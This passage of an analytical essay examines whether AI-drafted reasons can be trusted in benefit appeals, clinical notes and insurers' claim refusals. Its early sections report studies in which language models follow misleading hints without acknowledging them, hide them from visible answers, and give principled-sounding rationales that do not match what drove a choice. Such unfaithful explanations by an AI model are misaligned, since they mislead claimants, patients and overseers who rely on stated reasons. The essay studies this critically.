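*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the hint test to twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Hints about an earlier answer were acknowledged least often, in 35.5 per cent of cases. Benefit files often contain similar hints, since they usually include the claimant's earlier refusals. The percentages are rough, because different ways of classifying the same responses shifted the overall rate by up to 12.9 points. Some researchers also think hint tests exaggerate unfaithfulness.

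Many current models produce long working notes and a shorter visible answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 responses in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent, the notes mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4 per cent, and neither in 11.8 per cent. He searched for keywords, so he will have missed some paraphrases. Still, an official using a drafting tool will normally read only the visible answer, which is the less informative of the two.

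Keeping the notes would help a later reviewer, though perhaps less than it once would have. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. They also found that none of the three leading American developers publishes all five measures they recommend, one of which is faithfulness.

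The most encouraging evidence comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about health, business and ethics, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

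(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, their error rate would fall from 30 to 21 per cent, a reduction of 30 per cent, and that would be the score. Actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's stated reasons have no connection to how it behaves.

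But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car go straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It gave as its reason the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation misleads its readers in the same way as the letter in case E.

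Even if the model's explanation is unfaithful and something other than the date led it to recommend dismissal, the official in case C can still make the date her own reason. But a problem can appear across many appeals. Suppose a model recommends dismissal more readily for claimants with foreign names and always cites a genuine defect in the file. Most files contain some defect. She could check each one conscientiously and decide every appeal for a reason of her own, and claimants with foreign names would still lose more often, because nobody had looked for defects in the other files.

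### Explanations and accounts

How the model works matters less in cases B and E, because the decision it has to justify is a person's. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse: predicting what someone will decide, producing a plausible rationale for the decision, and explaining it by identifying something that actually shaped it. A plausible account is evidence only of the second, because a system given only the outcome and some familiar reasons could write equally convincing text.

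Wang suggests tests of whether a model explains a choice or merely narrates it, such as withholding the outcome or swapping it. A model that writes grounds for whichever outcome the official names, as in case B, would fail the swapping test. But Wang is writing about psychology, which aims to discover why people choose as they do. An official, unlike a research subject, can read the proposed reason and decide to act on it. Wang's argument shows that the model has not found her reason, but it doesn't settle whether she has since adopted the one it offered.

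*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) makes the contrary proposal, to stop asking what went on inside the model. It starts from a definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. The forum cannot observe anyone's inner processes, so it judges the explanation it receives. The paper applies the same standard to a model's rationale and treats the rationale as evidence of the model's priorities, even if the model composed it afterwards. Chubut's highest court took a similar position on judges.

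Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea by further training three models on everyday moral advice, some of it deliberately reversed to favour rule-breaking, and then giving them dilemmas about secrets and favouritism at work. The models trained on the reversed advice justified concealment by appealing to self-interest, and the researchers could trace this style of justification back to the training data. That helps an auditor who has hundreds of rationales to compare, but a claimant has only one and could easily be misled by it, because the same models also used respectable phrases such as "setting boundaries" to defend keeping quiet. Nguyen and colleagues call the model a "proxy actor" for the purposes of audit but do not suggest that it bears responsibility, so the forum still has to question the official.

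### What reviewers catch and what they let through

In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the human and the AI together were no more accurate with the explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

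*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 low-confidence questions, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy on those 46 by 17.4 percentage points. On the 76 questions the AI had got wrong, where a human reviewer was most needed, there was no significant gain, and people adopted a wrong answer more often than not.

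AI advice also seems to make people less willing to leave a question open. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to advice that was mostly wrong almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those with the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, and were more confident. Paying for correct answers helped only partly. An official deciding an appeal can leave the question open by adjourning and asking the surgery for a corrected note. If a confident draft makes that step feel unnecessary, the man loses the chance of a corrected note, and checking the draft's accuracy would not reveal that loss.

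Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons seems to help them reject flawed suggestions. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students at an American university spent twenty minutes drafting a research proposal. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each draft, four of them deliberately flawed. One introduced a bogus theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. In the main comparison, of 129 students, those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 per cent of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write down why accepted 41 per cent. Both groups accepted most of the sound suggestions (81 and 86 per cent).

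This gives some support to Dooling's view that writing forces people to notice problems. It also suggests that a little writing can be enough, since the effect appeared even though many of the students' justifications were superficial. A benefits office could require the official to write one sentence on why she accepts the reason given in the draft, but this would stop working if she asked the model to write it.

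Tao and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people who write with an opinionated model shift their stated views towards the model's, and that people who accept a lot of AI text report that the result feels less like theirs. A signer's feeling of ownership is therefore poor evidence of whether the reasons are her own, since she may come to believe a reason she would not call hers, or accept every ground in a letter that does not feel like hers.

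### Law students and unpaid debts

The experiment closest to official work concerns default judgments, which a court grants when the defendant never responds. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's papers. They have about four minutes per file, and the average file is about 55 pages long. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, and that in another 10 per cent the creditor should have received less.

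The researchers then built an assistant that goes through the legal requirements one at a time. It extracts quotations from the file, a program checks that each quotation occurs there, and the model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the pages. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant on twelve cases each. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0 per cent, and 25.9 per cent faster. They made 62 per cent fewer errors in judging whether the evidence supported the stated balance of the debt. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

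To test for bias that a conscientious reviewer cannot see, Worledge and colleagues also replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that Americans associate with different races and genders. The assistant's accuracy hardly changed.

Bansal's participants and these law students both received reasons along with a recommendation, yet the results differ. The most likely explanation is that the law students could easily check the reasons they were given. An argument for an answer encourages agreement, whereas a link to page 2 of the complaint lets a reviewer find out in seconds whether the answer is right. Worledge and colleagues designed the assistant with this in mind, citing earlier research in which evidence that people could check reduced over-reliance. A draft letter to a claimant is inherently an argument, so an official would probably review better if she saw the linked evidence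 first and read the letter only after making up her mind.

Summaries may be less useful than they look. In a 2024 experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe, Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the original cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In another study, with 59 law students, GPT-4 made drafting much faster but changed the quality little. These results are a reason to try highlighting, though they don't prove that the Australian minister in *McQueen* would have done better with a highlighted file than with his 13-page summary.

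The Los Angeles assistant also had an advantage that most drafting lacks, because lawyers had listed in advance everything it had to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission in AI-drafted legal text, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing precedent or fact. A reviewer can find errors of commission by checking what is in the draft, though an officer still passed Kémy Adé's invented job duties. Finding an omission, such as the job centre's letter in case C, requires doing the work again, because nothing in a draft points to what it leaves out. An office could reduce the risk by giving referees a list of the documents in each file, but the list would not show which arguments are missing from the draft.

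### Reasons for choices that nobody made

The discussion so far has treated the human reviewer's reasons as the reliable part. A 2005 study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, gives reason to doubt this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent.

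Most of the rest explained their choice, and independent raters judged these explanations as specific, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the face they had not picked had. Others gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally picked, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

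The effect extends beyond trivial choices such as picking a face. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in a park rate moral statements, then secretly reversed two of the statements and asked them to explain their ratings. Of these people, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. The experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) is closer to the official's work. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, then showed them the other one as their choice. They missed 91 per cent of 200 swaps, and their justifications for the swapped answers were no shorter and took no longer to give than those for answers they had actually chosen.

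How often people notice the manipulation varies a good deal. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5 per cent of 264 manipulated trials. People in the moral survey were more likely to notice when they had rated a statement strongly, although they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* that people were less confident about the swapped answers even when they had not noticed the swap, so some trace of the original choice seems to remain.

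The findings undermine an official's later account of her reasons as proof of why she decided as she did. When she defends the date months later, she may be sincere and still be wrong that it decided the appeal, which is a further reason to want a note she made before she opened the draft. The findings don't establish that a model's invented reasons are no worse than an official's, or that the law should ignore where reasons come from, because the experimenters had to deceive people about what they had chosen and nobody's income depended on the answer.

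Choice blindness also makes case E look less like dishonesty. Once the official signs, she has a letter in her own name that gives a date as her reason for dismissing the appeal. By the time the man complains, she may remember the date as her reason and have forgotten that she thought he was lying.

### Green's case against relying on a human reviewer

Many governments respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and shifting blame to the front-line officials who were supposed to catch the errors. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that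 its form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and under some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green's research finding that oversight often becomes procedural instead of substantive.

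Later writers have mostly accepted the diagnosis but disagreed about the remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes varying human oversight with the stakes. People would review approvals in aggregate, watch for exceptions in other cases, and decide individually when the sum is large or the person is vulnerable. This resembles Pasquale and Malgieri's rule that a program may grant a claim but not refuse one. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that the whole debate centres on the official. Even if the official exercises sound judgment, the person affected needs room to understand and question the decision.

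In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models published between January 2022 and March 2026. They found that writers call for human oversight without saying who should review, what evidence reviewers should use or what authority they should have to overrule the system. They also found that writers argue for most safeguards without measuring them, so the evidence Green demanded is still largely missing.

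The Los Angeles experiment is a partial answer to him. It shows that reviewers working with a machine can make fewer errors than either would alone when the task consists of checkable items and the tool shows where to look. He wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence beforehand. But the experiment doesn't support policies that merely put a person's name at the bottom of whatever the model writes, which were his main target.

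### From students to officials, doctors and directors

The law students had ten minutes for each case, an explicit checklist and no backlog. Working without AI, they rejected more defective cases than the court had. Among 92 requests in the audit sample, the court had refused none on the grounds studied, although six had defects that should have led to refusal. Staff with four minutes a case, or Nevada's referees with a planned five minutes a ruling, might benefit more from such a tool or rely on it more, but the experiment doesn't show which.

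Experience could make people better or worse at checking drafts. A referee who has decided a thousand appeals will recognise an odd doctor's note faster than a student, but she will also have seen hundreds of correct drafts in a row. Half of the suggestions in Tao and colleagues' experiment were bad, so their students had plenty of practice at finding faults. If an office's tool is wrong once in fifty times, its staff may stop looking for errors.

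Students are especially doubtful stand-ins for judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided cases under nearly the same conditions as an earlier experiment with real judges. The model followed precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions closely resembled those of students in the same experiment. Findings about whether students can spot a missing signature therefore probably apply to court staff, but findings about how students weigh a sympathetic story against a rule may not apply to judges. Professional status does not guarantee good judgment either. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which professional judges anchored on irrelevant numbers, and studies of asylum cases in which outcomes varied enormously between judges even though the cases were randomly assigned. A fair test would therefore compare officials using a model with how officials actually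 decide without one.

Experiments can measure mistakes in some decisions more easily than in others. Doctors often face questions that a biopsy or time will settle, so researchers can count their errors. A company board may buy a rival once in ten years, and nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise. An experiment could show whether directors raise fewer objections after reading a model's case for the purchase, but not whether the purchase was right. A benefit appeal can involve both kinds of question. Researchers can check whether the claimant's note covers the right week, but there is no correct answer about whether to overlook one missed interview.

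Nearly all the studies of reviewers measure accuracy, not whether the reasons are the reviewer's own. An official in case D with a good model would score very well on them. Mayne and colleagues' test could be used on people as well as models. A researcher could give the official a new appeal with the same facts, except that the note covers the right week, and have her decide it without a draft. If someone who had read only her previous letter could predict her decision, the reason in that letter was probably her own.

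## Doctors and insurers' medical reviewers

A doctor who recommends an operation gives the patient her reasons before the patient decides whether to have it, so a false or missing reason can change the decision. The official in the five cases has already decided when the man reads her letter. An insurer's medical reviewer is in a position closer to the official's. The reviewer, usually a doctor or a nurse, decides whether the insurer will pay for treatment, seldom meets the patient and explains a refusal by letter. Software can now draft the explanation for both the doctor and the reviewer.

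### What a doctor must tell a patient

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in Scotland. Diabetic mothers often have large babies, and there was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. Dr McLellan testified that she usually kept it from diabetic patients because, if told, most of them would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he suffered a severe injury from lack of oxygen.

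In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part of this test comes from an Australian case about a woman, already blind in one eye, who had asked anxiously about risks before an operation that could blind the other. Doctors therefore cannot use percentages alone to decide which risks to leave out.

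In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, regardless of what doctors customarily disclose. About half of American states follow this standard, and most of the others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

Under either standard, a doctor must do more than hand over a list. The judges in *Montgomery* described a dialogue that should leave the patient able to make an informed decision. They said a doctor does not fulfil her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", let alone by routinely demanding a signature on a consent form. The doctor must also explain why she considers one option medically better than the others.

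### Whether a model's explanation is enough

*Montgomery* does not require the doctor to compose the explanation. Hospitals have long given patients printed leaflets, and the judges noted that many patients also read about their treatment online. If the aim is for the patient to understand, a Polish speaker may learn more from a model's plain Polish version of the surgeon's leaflet than from the surgeon's own hurried explanation in English. The judges rejected the argument that consultations are too short for such discussions, and said the law should oblige even rushed doctors to pause and have them.

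A model does less well on the part of the test that concerns the particular patient. Suppose a pianist is considering a wrist operation that carries a small risk of a numb fingertip. Given only her age and the name of the operation, a model will probably list numbness among ten other risks in order of frequency. A surgeon who knows how she earns her living should mention numbness first. The model would do so too, but only if someone had listened to her and told it about her work. The legal test covers what the doctor knows or should know, so if the pianist mentioned her work and nobody typed it in, the surgeon is responsible for the omission.

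She may then ask whether the numbness would be permanent, or what would happen if she waited a year. A surgeon who has only read the draft aloud will struggle to answer. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, says in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that for consent to be valid, a physician must be able to explain the diagnosis and the options independently. It adds that consent is "not a list of AI-generated risks and benefits". This is close to what Hills means by understanding a reason. The patient can test the doctor's understanding before anything happens, whereas the man whose benefit appeal fails can ask his questions only afterwards.

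The doctor's recommendation depends on her reasons even more directly. Suppose Dr McLellan had asked a model for a letter explaining why a vaginal birth was the better choice. The model could have written a good one about recovery times and the risks of surgery, and every sentence might have been true. Lady Hale, one of the judges, thought from the evidence that the doctor's preference did "not look like a purely medical judgment". It seemed to her to rest on a view that vaginal birth was in some way morally better. A patient can accept or reject such a view only if she knows it is behind the recommendation. The model's letter would have hidden it behind medical reasons that the doctor had not relied on, as the official's letter does in case E.

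For the most part, a patient can weigh a list of risks without knowing her doctor's motives, since a one per cent risk is the same whoever describes it. But patients also rely on their doctor's advice because they assume it comes from the doctor's judgment of their case. They would discount it if they knew the doctor recommends the same thing to everybody.

Negligence law rarely covers this problem, because a patient must show that she suffered an injury she would otherwise have avoided. Mrs Montgomery succeeded partly because Dr McLellan had said that a diabetic patient who knew of the risk would have asked for a caesarean. A patient whose doctor reads out a model's text without understanding it, and whose operation goes well, has no claim, and only the doctor's regulator could object.

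### Notes that an AI scribe drafts

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The note commonly sets out what the patient reported, what the doctor found, her assessment and her plan. The recording is good evidence of what the patient reported, and of the doctor's findings if she describes them aloud. The assessment states her medical reasoning, which the recording contains only if she explained it to the patient.

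Suppose a 40-year-old man tells his doctor that his chest hurts. She presses on his ribs, he winces, and she tells him he has probably pulled a muscle. Her AI scribe drafts: "Musculoskeletal pain. Cardiac cause unlikely given age and absence of symptoms on exertion." This is more persuasive than her own assessment, but she never asked about exertion. If she signs the note, it will misstate both her reasoning and what she did. When the man arrives at a hospital a week later, the doctor there may read the note and not ask about exertion either. Misstated reasons can mislead a benefit claimant, but in medicine they can also mislead the next person who treats the patient.

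Such inventions are uncommon in any one sentence but less so in a whole note. Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that a language model had drafted from consultations. The consultation did not support something in 1.47 per cent of the sentences, and the model had left out 3.45 per cent of what it should have recorded. They judged 44 per cent of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If errors fell at random, a note of thirty sentences would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one invention. Newer models probably do better, but in a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) found that the doctors still occasionally noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, a measure that excludes any errors they missed.

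How closely a doctor can check a draft depends on when she reads it. Straight after the consultation, she remembers whether she asked the patient about exertion. At seven in the evening, after twenty-five patients, she may have little besides the draft to remind her. The experiments on choice blindness suggest that she may then mistake the draft's reasoning for what she thought at the time.

The Health Professional Councils Authority's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, written for practitioners in New South Wales, therefore asks doctors whether they have considered how long the checking will take, since they may need to change their schedules to allow for it. This is awkward for a product whose main attraction is saving time, but doctors could use some of the time they save on typing to check the note. The authority also asks whether the note accurately reflects the consultation.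 That is the right question for the patient's history and the examination, but the assessment should reflect what the doctor thought, and only she can check that. She could dictate one sentence of assessment before opening the draft, as the official jots down her ground in case A, and let the scribe write the rest.

### What medical regulators expect

Regulators in several countries agree that responsibility lies with the doctor. The federation notes in its report that American medical boards regulate doctors, not tools, and it holds the doctor ultimately responsible for harm from using AI. It also reports that inadequate record-keeping was a basis for 6 per cent of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. It advises that doctors who use scribes still have a duty to review the records and will probably be accountable if an inaccurate record harms a patient.

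Ahpra, Australia's national regulator of health practitioners, says in *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* that practitioners must apply human judgment to any AI output. Australia's medicines regulator approves some AI tools as medical devices, but this does not reduce the practitioner's responsibility. The medicines regulator generally does not assess AI scribes, because they are not built for a therapeutic purpose, so the doctor's checking matters more. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) makes clinicians accountable for every AI output that informs a decision, a finding or a documented record.

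The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires in *Good medical practice* that patients' records be clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible. The doctor is responsible for this, whatever she uses to write them. Under the Council's 2008 consent guidance, which the judges quoted in *Montgomery*, the doctor explains the options and may recommend one, but must not pressure the patient to accept it.

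These rules settle who is responsible for an adopted text. On whether the reasons must also be the doctor's own, the American federation is the most demanding. It says a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to give a rationale for doing so, and that simply implementing the recommendation without one may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". If a program chooses the right antibiotic more often than a tired doctor does, a patient may prefer a doctor who follows it, and the rule allows her to. Her rationale could be "This program has outperformed specialists on infections like yours, and nothing in your history makes you an exception", but she can honestly say this only if she has looked at the history.

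Two parts of the report's advice may work badly. It advises a doctor who departs from the AI's recommendation to document why and to be prepared to defend herself if the patient does badly. It also advises a doctor who follows the recommendation to be prepared to explain why, but puts less emphasis on writing the reason down. This gives a doctor with ten minutes per patient a reason to agree with the AI, much as Nevada's process does for its unemployment referees.

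The other concerns programs too complex for anyone to follow. The federation does not want to ban them, but it expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the program reached its output and to explain why acting on it meets the standard of care. She can explain why acting on it meets the standard, but to interpret how the program reached its output she will often have only the program's own explanation, and experiments show that such explanations can leave out what produced the answer. Requiring an interpretation she cannot check encourages her to accept an explanation that may be wrong. It would be better to let her say that she does not know how the program works, and to ask for evidence of how well it works on patients like this one.

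All this assumes that a doctor is present. In 2026 companies were testing AI that diagnoses and prescribes with little or no supervision, and the FSMB (2026) set up a workgroup to draft model guidelines for state boards on such tools. Rules written for the person who signs will be of little help when no one is there to adopt the AI's reasons.

### What an insurer must explain

American insurers also rely on a doctor's notes to decide whether care the doctor orders, such as a scan or a stay in a nursing facility, is medically necessary, and they may refuse to pay if they decide it is not. If a scribe has embellished the doctor's assessment, an insurer can therefore pay for care it should not have covered or refuse payment that the patient needed.

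Under federal rules, an employer's health plan that refuses a claim must state its specific reasons and the plan terms behind them. If the plan refuses because the care is not medically necessary, it must also explain the scientific or clinical judgment, applying the plan's terms to the patient's circumstances, or offer to supply that explanation free of charge. On appeal, someone new must review the claim. If the refusal rested on a medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional with suitable training who had no part in the first decision.

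These rules developed when a tailored explanation took effort to write. A model can now produce one for each of thousands of refusals, naming the patient's age, diagnosis and last blood test. The rules require the plan to explain a clinical judgment, which assumes that somebody made one. Whether a doctor has to make that judgment at the first stage depends mostly on other sources, such as the plan's own wording, state law and Medicare's separate rules. The suits against Cigna and UnitedHealth depended on those sources.

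### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing documents, that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how the system works and when the company uses it.

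Members of Cigna's health plans sued in a federal court in California that July. They allege that PxDx picks out treatments that do not match preset criteria, and that doctors then reject the claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening a patient's file. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied breaking federal law on employers' plans.

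The court has so far ruled on which claims may proceed, for most purposes assuming that the allegations were true. Judge Dale Drozd considered a plan that promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because the plaintiffs themselves said that doctors used PxDx. Drozd found that this reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He held that no administrator could reasonably read the plan that way, even under the most deferential standard.

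He reached the same result under a California statute, which lets only a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. He thought a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna's argument resembles Cofone's view that a human always decides. Cofone wants to keep people responsible for what their software does, whereas Cigna relied on the doctors' involvement to show that it had done what the plan required. A person's involvement can be enough to make them answerable for a decision but still fall short of the judgment that was promised. McMahon made a similar distinction in the cancelled grants case.

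Drozd ruled for Cigna on other points. Three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not pursue the complaint about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that patients receive a distinctive letter when PxDx leads to a refusal, and that the company had sent these three no such letter. They offered no evidence to the contrary. Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the unpaid benefits.

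The surviving part of the lawsuit is mostly about how Cigna decides claims, and the remaining plaintiffs can seek an order making it change its methods. Drozd noted that a court can also order a plan to reconsider a claim it refused on the wrong standard, but that the plaintiffs had not asked for this. That remedy would fit case D well, since the patient is entitled to have a doctor review the claim but may not be entitled to the money.

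No court has yet ruled on what Cigna's doctors did. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case may go ahead on behalf of all affected members. The schedule then in force set a trial for November 2027. A parallel suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

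### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's own health insurance. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

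The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict, instead of doctors, to decide when to stop paying, and that staff had to follow it or be dismissed. The tool compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter cites reporting on internal documents in which the subsidiary that built the tool set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth told the court that it did not use nH Predict. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum describes it as a tool that supports care and says that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

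Reports about the case often cite a "90 per cent error rate" for nH Predict. The figure comes from the complaint and is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. Only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all refusals, which nobody has measured, could be much lower.

Potter's figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same gap on a larger scale. In 2023 the plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed against about 12 per cent of these refusals, and nobody reviewed the rest again. The plans or reviewers reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals under appeal, or roughly a tenth of all refusals.

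In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim decided which claims against UnitedHealth could continue, assuming the allegations were true. Patients must normally finish a four-stage appeal before suing. None of the plaintiffs had, but Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that neared the last stage. If that were true, hardly any refusal would ever have come before a judge.

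He then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare rules displace state law on how plans decide and what they must cover. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's documents said that its clinical staff and physicians made the decisions and did not mention AI, so he could consider whether the company had kept its word without having to apply Medicare's standards himself. The result is a little perverse, because the patients can enforce a sentence in their insurance documents but cannot use state law to enforce the principle behind it. If an insurer rewrote the sentence, future patients might have no such claim.

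In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce records going back as far as January 2017, before it used nH Predict. They include documents analysing the tool, performance reviews and pay data for the staff and medical directors who handled these claims, and the identities of those who took part in refusing 300 patients. She relied on a US Senate report that found the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after it began using the tool in 2019. Pay and targets are useful evidence because a reviewer with power on paper to disagree may still have had strong reasons not to.

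According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), on 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) describes the new argument as a filed-rate defence, under which courts may not award damages that would in effect alter a regulator-approved price. This defence does not concern who made the decisions, a question no court has ruled on. Humana, which also used the tool, faces a similar suit.

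### Laws on who must decide

The federal Medicare rule is strict, though it plays only a small part in the suit. As Tunheim summarised it, a Medicare Advantage plan must decide medical necessity by considering whether the care is reasonable or necessary, along with the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the decision, and the notice must give specific reasons. The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care because of that prediction alone.

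California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which has applied since January 2025, adds to the statute at issue in the Cigna case. Under the Act, a software tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not solely group data, and may not itself refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history.

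Other states followed in 2025, with different wording. Texas bars those who review treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Arizona, whose law took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review a refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

The differences matter when a reviewer reads a draft and agrees with it. Arizona's wording permits this if she also looks at the file and thinks about it, as in case C. A court could read "partly" in the Texas law to forbid it, since the tool's proposal contributes to the refusal, or might say that only the human decision counts. The older California provision governs who may refuse, so a careless insurer could claim to satisfy it with a licensed doctor in case D, as Cigna tried to do. The newer one also specifies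 what that doctor must consider.

Federal law generally keeps these state laws from applying to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. Tunheim's ruling shows how far Medicare law displaces them for older people. None of the three laws sets a minimum time for a review, so it would be arguable whether a doctor who opens each file for ten seconds complies.

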